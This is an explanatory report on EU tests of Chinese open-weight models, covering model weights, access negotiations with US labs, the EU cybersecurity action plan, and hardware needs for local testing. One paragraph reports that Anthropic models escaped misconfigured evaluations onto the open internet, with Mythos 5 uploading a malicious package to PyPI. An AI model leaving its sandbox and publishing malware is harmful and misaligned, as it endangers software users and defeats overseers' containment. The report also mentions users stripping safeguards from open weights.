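# The ENISA and JRC tests of Chinese open-weight AI models

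## What did the two EU bodies confirm, and what is an open-weight model?

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, are testing artificial intelligence models from China. These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are open-weight, meaning their developers have published them in a form that anyone can download and run.

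The tests became public in early October 2026. Three EU officials confirmed them to the news outlet Politico, and neither body had spoken of them before. Stanciuc (2026) relayed Politico's report on the technology site The Next Web on 9 October, in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

### Two separate efforts

The JRC's study covers the capabilities, limitations and risks of Chinese models and of leading American and European systems, Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki told Politico. The researchers run the Chinese models on the JRC's own secure computers and have not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. Berestecki said the Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

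No official has linked the JRC's tests to GPT@JRC, the in-house platform through which it supplies officials with language models. The tests could have been a trial run for that platform, but Berestecki gave a different purpose for them. *The Proof Is in the Eating*, a study of how the JRC adopted language models, reports that the centre has been building GPT@JRC since spring 2023 and that the platform serves more than 10,000 knowledge workers.

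A second Commission official, whom Stanciuc does not name, told Politico that safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's tests. Berestecki's list includes risks, so the researchers will presumably address them. But searching a model for hidden behaviour, for example, is slow, specialised work, and a broad comparison of abilities will mostly not find such behaviour. The JRC study will therefore probably not establish whether Chinese models are safe.

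ENISA's effort is smaller, at least as publicly described. Juhan Lepassaar, the agency's executive director, told Politico in an interview on Wednesday 7 October that ENISA is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. The agency can compare them with American models because it already has access to advanced ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Given ENISA's job, the obvious guess is that it wants to know how good the models are at attacking and defending computer systems, but Stanciuc reports nothing from Lepassaar about the purpose.

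A good deal is missing from this account:

- The names of the models. "Chinese open-weight models" covers a large and mixed group, and a finding about one company's model tells you little about another's.
- The methods. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Whether the European testers go beyond ordinary evaluations is unknown.
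- The start dates. Developers replace their models every few months, so a study that began in the spring may have examined models that hardly anyone would now choose.
- The results, even preliminary ones.
- Any promise to publish. The JRC puts out a lot of its research, so a paper is plausible, but no official has committed to one.

As far as Stanciuc reports, Berestecki also did not say which American and European systems are in the comparison. Neither body appears to have said anything more publicly as of early December 2026.

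### What the weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the text that a user types into short pieces (words or parts of words) and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, using other numbers that stay the same from one use to the next. Those fixed numbers are the weights, or parameters. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every piece of text that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In shorthand:

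*probabilities for the next piece = f(text so far; weights)*

Here *f* is the order in which the multiplications happen, and for an open-weight model it fits into a modest amount of published code. Nearly everything that separates a good model from a useless one of the same design is in the weights. They begin as random numbers. During training, a program runs the model over enormous amounts of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made this probability higher. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses harmful requests. After training, the weights stay fixed, and together they determine how the model behaves. But nobody can simply look at the weights and see how the model will behave. No line in the file contains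 the rule for refusing, which is a large part of why testers have to run the model.

Publishing the weights therefore gives others the finished model. *Open-weight models*, an ongoing collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, uses the term "open-weight" for models whose core parameters are public. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells the model's answers.

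A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, the file is 3 terabytes, and nearly all of it has to be held in the memory of specialised chips for the model to run at a useful speed. A research centre with its own computing cluster can manage this, but most companies would rent the machines.

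### A model on one's own computers and a model on a company's servers

Take first the question of who sees the data. A user of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers, which have to process it in readable form in order to answer. The developer may promise not to keep it, and the user has to trust the promise. Someone who runs downloaded weights sends nothing to anyone. This is just as true of a Chinese model as of any other, since weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. (The software around them can, so a careful tester cuts the machine off from the internet.)

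When people use a Chinese model through its maker's own service, however, their data goes to the maker. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying the model on launch day through Moonshot's API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's servers. This was the only way to use the model at the time, because Moonshot had promised the weights for a later date. Once the weights are out, a European cloud company can download them and sell access to the model, in which case the data goes to that company and not to Moonshot. So we can't tell where an organisation's data goes just from knowing that it uses a Chinese model.

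Open weights also change who can modify the model. Only the developer can alter a closed model, and it can do so without telling anyone, so a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. A downloaded model stays the same unless its owner changes it, so the JRC could repeat an experiment in two years on exactly the same weights, and another laboratory could check the result. But the owner can also train the model further, including to remove its refusals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission to an EU consultation, warns that users can strip out such safeguards with minimal effort and that thousands of stripped variants already circulate. The submission advocates special rules for open-weight AI, and a count of variants doesn't show how many people use them, but the technical point that users can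 remove safeguards still holds. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall draws the policy conclusion that safeguards that depend on the developer's control reach their limit once the developer has given that control away.

A company can also cut off a customer's or a country's access to a closed model, and the company's own government can force it to do so. Euronews (2026) reported that Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's advanced models in 2026 and later lifted them, which restored access worldwide. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but copies that other people have already downloaded keep working.

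Nobody can take back the open-weight models already released to European users, but a developer or its government could withhold future ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in Chinese rules might be near. In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, considered the alarm about this overblown, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. They also reported that some observers worried the framework could be used for tighter control later.

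This is why Berestecki could say that the JRC had asked the Chinese companies for nothing. European testers have had to negotiate for access to closed models. When The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, OpenAI had offered access to a model, but the talks with Anthropic had produced only "good exchanges".

### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

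Many people, including some of the developers, call these models open-source. The term comes from ordinary software, where programmers need the source code to understand a program, change it and rebuild it from scratch. Rebuilding a model from scratch requires the training data and the code that ran the training, not just the weights, and most developers keep at least the data private.

The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), from a European project, says that most leading models are either closed or only partly open, with public weights but little information on training. The project released a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, along with the multilingual web data, the instruction data, and the code for training and evaluation. Outsiders can therefore look up what went into the model, which they would have to guess for a typical open-weight release. The European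 Open Source AI Index (2026), an academic comparison of how open different models are, lists many such releases. Its entry for one of Alibaba's Qwen models gives even the underlying base model as "unspecified".

A model's licence is separate from the disclosure of its training data, though people often confuse the two. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that DeepSeek published its V4.1-Flash model under the MIT License, a short software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Legally, that is about as open as a model can be, but the licence doesn't require DeepSeek to disclose anything about the data. ENISA and the JRC can measure what a model does and inspect the numbers inside it, but without the training data they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether someone slipped doctored text into that data.

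### Who does what in Brussels

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission and was not one of the two testers, can ask a developer for such information. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Its full powers took effect in August 2026. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained beforehand that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to a model would be binding from then on, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported. The right of access is more valuable for closed models. The Office can download an open-weight model like anyone else, so the right to information matters more there, because it covers what the weights do not reveal. Whether the Office has the capacity to use these powers is a separate question. When the article appeared,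 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety.

ENISA has no such powers, so it cannot fine an AI developer or order a model off the market. It advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity and gives them practical support. According to Agence Europe, it also helps the enforcers by supporting the Commission department responsible for digital policy, which houses the AI Office.

The JRC does research for policymakers, and some of it already bears on the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published a collection of external scientific reports on how to evaluate general-purpose models by their computing power, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks, and it expected the findings to inform regulatory work under the Act. Results from the present study could plausibly be used the same way, but no official has said that they will be, and Stanciuc does not mention a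 role for the AI Office in either effort. The Commission has separate plans for tests that support enforcement. In July, the European Commission (2026) announced an EU evaluation capacity that should contribute to the AI Office's regulatory function and start operating in 2027.

So the October confirmation concerned research and technical advice. No one has opened a case against a Chinese developer because of it.

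### The Chinese developers and their models

Four companies matter most here. ENISA and the JRC have not named any models, so the tests may include models from any of the four, or from none of them.

- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model. It launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026, with 552 billion parameters. The model handles images as well as text and can take in a million tokens (the short pieces of text described above) at once. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) covered an update in October, V4.1-Flash-1017, for which DeepSeek claims better benchmark scores, quicker work and shorter answers.
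- Moonshot AI, from Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July.
- Zhipu, which also goes by the name Z.ai, makes the GLM series. Shen gave its GLM-5.2 in July as an example of a Chinese model that was closing in on the best closed ones. Its successor GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities in October.
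- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. According to the investor Tunguz, it previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July. A preview is not a release of weights, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its largest Qwen models to itself. "Chinese" and "open-weight" overlap a great deal, but they are not synonyms.

The field includes others besides these four. Franzen lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, among the leaders that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October.

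People disagree about why companies would give away something so expensive to make. *Beyond the Race*, a November 2026 essay in the Green European Journal, argues that Beijing cares more about spreading its technology and gaining influence than about winning a race to superintelligence. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee describes open weights as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make the world depend on China, and finds that the phase of charging for the technology has begun. Both see wide distribution as the aim, but the committee considers it more of a threat.

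### How far behind the best closed models?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, on the best recent estimate, although the answer depends heavily on the measure used. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score, and counted the days in between as the lag.

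On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on the scale, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no stronger open-weight model came out in that time. The lag therefore drops with each big open-weight release and grows daily until the next, so a single figure holds only for its date. In Raschka's earlier cases, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

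Epoch AI reached a similar result using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May, it found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at around three months.

Other measures are less flattering. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked with 17 selected benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, meaning that outsiders cannot see the questions. On the public ones, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models roughly four to six months behind. On the private ones it was eight to ten. The likeliest explanation is that public questions find their way into training data, or that developers tune their models to the tests everyone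 quotes, and that makers of open models do more of this or profit more from it. With about 110 data points in total the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction is a warning to anyone who wants to judge a model by its published scores. (It is also a decent argument for a body like the JRC to write test questions of its own and keep them secret.)

The lag also varies by skill. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September on an Epoch AI spatial reasoning test that used photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and by six to seven months in October on cyber tasks.

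At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked closer to the frontier than these results suggest. Willison noted that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, another measure by the same testing firm, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. He called it the first time that an open-weight model, or one about to become so, had done this well against the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists ten tests behind the score, from coding and office work to hard exam questions. Raschka's result differs partly because it is based on different tests and partly because Claude Fable 5.2 came out only later. All these figures compare products on sale, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

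### Open-weight models from outside China

A European organisation that wants to run a strong model on its own machines can choose a non-Chinese one. In the same week as the confirmation, the French company Mistral presented Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and described it as the strongest open-weight system built outside China. Mistral did not claim that it beats the Chinese models. Politico reported that week that a large German technology firm had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models.

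The American alternative is newer still. In November the House Homeland Security Committee was still complaining that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market demands. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's scale, the best result for an American open-weight model and a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. That puts Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is itself about three months behind the closed frontier. In points, however, Ergo is much closer to Kimi, at 14 behind, than Kimi is to the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 31 behind.

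## How do the tests fit the EU's plan for AI and cybersecurity?

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a twelve-page policy paper dated 7 July, gives ENISA and the JRC a joint assignment to build a shared platform for testing AI. They already had this assignment when officials confirmed the tests in October, but the plan does not mention Chinese models.

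According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would come with the plan, so it has no legal force. It contains nine key actions:

| No. | Action | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which must include cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| 2 | Blueprint for structured access to advanced models | Commission with ENISA | Q4 2026 |
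| 3 | Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity | ENISA and JRC | Q4 2026 |
| 4 | Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI securely | ENISA with other EU bodies | from Q3 2026 |
| 5 | Better handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA, industry | from Q3 2026 |
| 6 | Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA with partners | Q4 2026 |
| 7 | Grand Challenge on repairing flaws with AI | Commission with EU cyber bodies | Q4 2026 |
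| 8 | Computing power for running advanced models in Europe | Commission and member states | no date |
| 9 | Training for security staff | Commission, member states, industry | Q4 2026 |

The plan uses "open source" in two senses. In action 6 it means ordinary programs with public code, many of which run in power stations and hospitals. Elsewhere it means AI models, though most of these are, strictly speaking, only open-weight.

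### The premise that open models are catching up

The European Commission writes that frontier abilities are concentrated in a few models for now, but open models keep improving, and it expects those abilities to reach more and more people, including criminals. The same trend helps defenders, because a hospital or grid operator can use an open model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers do.

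In a July paper on security in the age of frontier AI, ENISA (2026) expected that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, or around the spring or early summer of 2027. It added that skilled experts can already get comparable results with existing models. The support for this is thin, since the only reference is a blog post from a security firm. But in October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that ENISA's estimate was, if anything, a little too long.

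Press accounts place a breach of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open weights, in July as well. A breach in July cannot have prompted the Commission's plan, because ENISA already described the plan as "upcoming" in the same paper, which it finished in June. The plan does not refer to the breach.

A lag of a few months matters because attackers can now exploit software flaws much faster than before. Usually somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer publishes a repair (a patch), and customers install it later. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to work out what was wrong, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. This used to take experts weeks or longer, which gave customers time to install the patch. According to industry research cited by ENISA, attackers can now write an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes.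 Once inside, they need a median of 72 minutes to get data out.

*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an April post from CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU institutions, cites an even starker figure. A Google report puts the mean time to exploit a new flaw at minus seven days, so on average the attacks begin a week before a patch exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull that mean below zero even if most attacks come after the patch. All these numbers come from an industry that sells protection. Still, they point in the same direction, and nobody seems to be arguing that the time for patching is getting longer.

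Defenders who use AI to look for flaws have a different problem, which is too many findings. One company told ENISA that it had about 80 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 per day. Someone has to check these reports, decide which flaws are urgent, write patches and make sure the patches don't break anything. ENISA therefore thinks organisations should move people from finding flaws to sorting and fixing them.

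ENISA's figures on actual attacks are less dramatic. Its *Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), published in September, found that 51.3% of the activity recorded in 2025 consisted of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Ideology drove 57.3% of the activity. Neither kind of activity requires an advanced AI model. ENISA also found that criminals, state-linked hackers and disinformation groups kept building AI into their operations, but 2025 ended months before the models that alarmed EU officials appeared.

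ENISA's tone was sharper by November. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) covered a new ENISA report and added that AI also creates opportunities for defence. ENISA had used the word "industrialising" in July about the search for flaws, to mean that each additional flaw costs less to find and more flaws are found. So the case for the plan's premise rests mostly on what models can do and how quickly attackers now move, and much less on a count of attacks that would have failed without AI.

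### How ENISA got the American models

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security holes that the company gave it only to vetted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. ENISA was not among the first organisations to get access.

OpenAI was quicker to offer the EU access to a model. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that on 11 May the Commission welcomed the company's intention to provide GPT-5.5 and said it would like a similar solution from Anthropic. It was not yet clear which EU body would receive the OpenAI model.

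Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that EU rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Regnier then said, in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed".

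The offer followed a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* quoted an ENISA official confirming that the agency still had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides first had to agree on how ENISA would keep such a model secure.

US export controls then barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Even Anthropic's staff outside the United States could not use either model. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

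On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA got it within about a week. MLex lists GPT-5.6-Cyber among the models OpenAI had provided before Astra.

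This sequence conflicts with *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which reported in July that ENISA had already gained restricted access through Project Glasswing. That probably refers to the agreement in principle, because Regnier presented the access as new in September.

Techzine reported that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The defence-only restriction could complicate the comparison with Chinese models. Finding a flaw in a European program counts as defence, but it is not public whether the terms also allow ENISA to have Mythos 5 carry out a whole attack on a simulated network to see how far it gets.

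ENISA got both models by negotiation, and the AI Act's power to demand access belongs to the AI Office. The Next Web therefore seems to overstate the Act's role when it presents the episode as an early example of the Act at work.

ENISA does not have to negotiate for access to an open-weight model. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, ENISA could have downloaded all 3 terabytes in just under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. For access to Mythos, it waited five months from the first announcement. However, a criminal group can download the open model just as quickly, and nobody vets the people who download it.

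### The Blueprint for structured access

Under structured access, a developer gives a powerful model only to approved users, on set terms, as in Project Glasswing. The European Commission accepts that there can be good safety reasons for this, but it complains that developers, most of them non-European, often don't explain who is eligible or how to apply. A European power company with a good reason to use such a model may therefore spend months finding out whether it qualifies.

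The Commission plans to address this with a guidance document, the European Blueprint for structured access, which it is writing with ENISA. The document is to set out:

- criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and a way to identify them
- security conditions, so that a model doesn't leak through the organisation that receives it
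- a mechanism for getting eligible organisations their access faster, with early notice from developers about planned programmes
- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

The last item is clearly about events like those of June, and The Record reads it that way, noting that Washington also imposed restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then withdrew them. The measures themselves are still undecided. A Commission document cannot restore access to an American model, but it could specify who informs the affected hospitals and grid operators and which other model they use in the meantime. An open-weight model that is already installed is the obvious substitute, although the Commission doesn't make this connection. It does say that it will explore buying access jointly with member states.

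The Blueprint will not oblige developers to do anything, but the Commission argues that the AI Act gives them an indirect reason to follow it. Under the Act, developers of the most capable models have to reduce large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists staged access as one possible way. A company that used the EU's criteria could cite them as part of its safety measures. This gives companies some incentive, but Bertuzzi is right that Brussels offers little here beyond recommendations and negotiation. The experience with Mythos supports his view, since an EU agency backed by Parliament and the Commission needed more than three months to get access after it was offered.

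### The joint testing platform

Organisations with access to a model still need to find out whether it is useful to them. The European Commission therefore wants ENISA and the JRC to run a secure platform where critical infrastructure operators and public authorities can try out models for security work, such as scanning for flaws, fixing them and responding to attacks. CERT-EU, Europol, sectoral authorities and member states are to help. According to a footnote, an existing JRC platform could be upgraded for this purpose.

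ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, decides who can join the platform. Participants bring their own access keys, the password-like codes that identify a customer's programs to a model provider. They use their own tools, pay their own costs and are responsible for their own methods, and they follow common rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA and the JRC then combine the results.

Because participants must bring their own keys, the platform doesn't give anyone access to a model. A hospital that Anthropic has not approved for Mythos can't test Mythos there, and would have to hope that the Blueprint leads to access. The rule also suits closed models better than downloaded ones, which come without a key. A participant could rent an open-weight model from a cloud company and use that company's key, or run the model on its own machines, but it is unclear whether the platform will provide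 chips for this.

The tests of attacks and repairs will take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people can try attacks and defences without touching real systems. The Commission wants to extend existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may get pooled information from the tests in return.

For example, a hypothetical regional electricity company might want to test whether a model would help its four-person security team.

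1. ENISA admits the company to the platform. The company brings a key for a closed model and, for comparison, an open-weight model on a server that it rents.
2. The staff choose a cyber range that imitates an electricity company, with office computers, a control room and simulated substations. They hide 20 known flaws in it.
3. They run each model as an agent. This means that the model picks a command, a program carries it out on the simulated network, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next command, and so on. The closed model reports 45 flaws. Fifteen of them are among the planted 20, and the other 30 turn out to be false alarms. The open-weight model finds only 12 of the 20 but raises just 3 false alarms.
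4. The staff install the repairs that the models propose. One of the repairs restarts a substation controller, and part of the simulated town loses power for three minutes.
5. The company passes its results on, and ENISA combines them with those from other participants.

The closed model found 75% of the flaws and the open-weight model found 60%, so the closed model would rank higher on detection alone. But if each false alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the team would spend ten hours on the closed model's false alarms and one hour on the open-weight model's. A small team might sensibly prefer the open-weight model. The power cut in step 4 is the kind of failure ENISA worries about when it discusses letting AI patch systems automatically. A human committee is too slow to approve each repair, but an unchecked repair can take down the service it was supposed to protect.

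Letting participants choose their own tools and methods also makes their results harder to compare. The electricity company's 75% depends on the flaws it planted and on the program around the model, and a bank with a different setup might get 40% from the same model. Unless ENISA persuades participants to run at least a few of the same tasks, the pooled results will be more useful for learning which jobs AI helps with than for ranking models.

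A cyber range also has to be sealed off from the internet. The day before ENISA's access became public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, The Next Web reported. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software.

Neither the platform nor the Blueprint appears to have come out by early December 2026, with less than a month of the fourth quarter left. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* page still describes both as forthcoming. The plan treats them as separate key actions, although Techzine describes the platform as part of the Blueprint.

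### What the present tests are not

In the work that officials confirmed in October, as far as anyone has described it, ENISA and the JRC examine the models themselves. The platform, which also involves both bodies, is for outside organisations to try models on their own kind of work. The tests could still help the two bodies decide how to set up the platform. They could also inform key action 4, which requires ENISA to publish advice on the secure use of available AI models. ENISA would struggle to do that well without having tried the Chinese ones. Both links are guesses, though plausible ones.

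The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 will assess systemic risks, the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, and what developers do to reduce those risks. The platform, by contrast, is mainly for trying out security applications, the European Commission writes in footnote 19 of the plan. According to footnote 25, testing for cyber resilience checks whether a model is suitable for a particular security task. An evaluation for the AI Act checks how dangerous the model is and how well the developer's protections work, and the evaluation takes other skills and resources.

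The same model can do well on a test of its usefulness to defenders and badly on a risk evaluation. For example, an electricity company would value a model that is excellent at tracing intruders, but a risk evaluator would object if the model also told anyone who asked how to break into a bank. A model that refused every question about security would get the opposite results. So if ENISA reports one day that a Chinese model is good at finding flaws, that won't show that the model is safe or that its developer complies with the AI Act.

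The Commission describes the evaluation capacity as independent support for developers and for the AI Office. It won't issue certificates either. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* stresses testing before release. The capacity will depend on developers' willingness to share unreleased models, and Bertuzzi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power over them. Testing before release matters even more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. It is doubtful that a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing would send its weights to an EU evaluator in advance, and the plan offers no specific solution.

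### Advice to use open models, when the best are Chinese

The European Commission tells organisations to start using the AI that is already available now, including open-source models, to find flaws and detect attacks. Elsewhere it recommends the full range of models, "in particular those that are open source".

A security team that followed the Commission's advice in July and took the strongest model it could download would very probably have picked a Chinese one, because neither Mistral's Large 4 nor Amazon's Ergo was out yet. Ergo has since improved the choice, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads. The Commission also writes that the use of AI in cybersecurity must not create new strategic dependencies, but it doesn't explain how a hospital should weigh that risk against the benefit of using the strongest model.

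The EU's long-term answer is European models. A consortium called EUROPA has won computing time on the EU's supercomputers to build an open-source model in all 24 official languages. The Commission estimates that reaching the frontier would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors. The Record compares this with the plan's 200 million euros from research programmes and 100 million from an investment fund, and with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone expects to invest this year.

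In the meantime, under key action 8, the EU promises computing power in its AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, for running advanced models "on sovereign compute". Developers of closed models would have to hand over their weights for this, and there is little sign that any will, so the models run there will mostly be open-weight. The plan does not restrict which countries these models may come from. It only sets a general aim that Europe should have its own AI for sensitive uses such as defence.

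## How is an open-weight model tested on one's own computers?

Neither the JRC nor ENISA has described its methods. Testers of open-weight models generally follow the steps below, but either body may change or skip some of them.

Two earlier pieces of work give some idea of what EU testers know. In 2025, JRC researchers published a long review of problems with AI benchmarks. That July, the AI Office joined government institutes from eight countries in an exercise on testing AI agents. The AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested two open models, called Model E and Model F. The aim was to learn about testing, not to rank models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues,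 2026) reports many problems during the exercise.

### Getting the files and checking them

A tester first downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face. A large model comes as dozens of big files and a few small ones, including a vocabulary for splitting text into tokens and a template for formatting conversations. If the tester uses the wrong template, the model receives its instructions in a format it wasn't trained on, and the test will probably understate its abilities.

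Next, the tester computes a checksum for each file. This is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if even one number in the file changes. If the string matches the one the developer published, the tester has the developer's file. It is safer to get the published string from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can also replace the string. The risk is real, since intruders breached Hugging Face in July.

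A matching checksum means that the file is the one the developer meant to publish. It is no evidence that the model is safe, because the file would still include anything harmful the developer put there on purpose.

The files can also carry an ordinary computer virus. Some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Newer formats hold only numbers, but some models still come with their own code, which somebody has to read before it runs on a Commission computer.

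### How much hardware it takes

The memory that the weights take up follows from a simple sum:

*memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A model with one trillion parameters, the size of Mistral's Large 4, needs about 1,000 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. A common type of data-centre processor has 141 GB of memory, so the tester needs at least eight of them for the 8-bit version or four for the 4-bit version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its 3 trillion parameters, needs at least 22 at 8 bits or 11 at 4 bits.

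Published figures are close to the sum's results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives 706 GiB (758 GB) for a model with 375 billion parameters at 16 bits, while the sum gives 750 GB. *KronQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reports that a 70-billion-parameter model needed 138 to 141 GB at 16 bits, which takes two 80 GB processors, and 35 to 39 GB at 4 bits, which fits on one.

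The model also needs working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights. For every token in the text so far, the software keeps some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If a trillion-parameter model stores 100 kilobytes per token, a text of a million tokens takes up another 100 GB. That fits in the 128 GB left on the eight processors after loading the 8-bit weights, but not in the 64 GB left on the four processors after loading the 4-bit weights. With shorter texts, the spare memory determines how many tests can run at the same time.

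Such large models run at a tolerable speed because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. The model in *K2-Horizon* reads 47 of its 706 GiB per token, since each token passes through only 8 of 192 blocks, called experts. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

Using fewer bits means rounding the weights, which can make a model worse. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations that Kurtic and colleagues ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit format that spaces its values more finely near zero did not measurably reduce performance. Rounding to 8-bit whole numbers reduced it by 1 to 3%, and 4-bit versions often did about as well as 8-bit ones.

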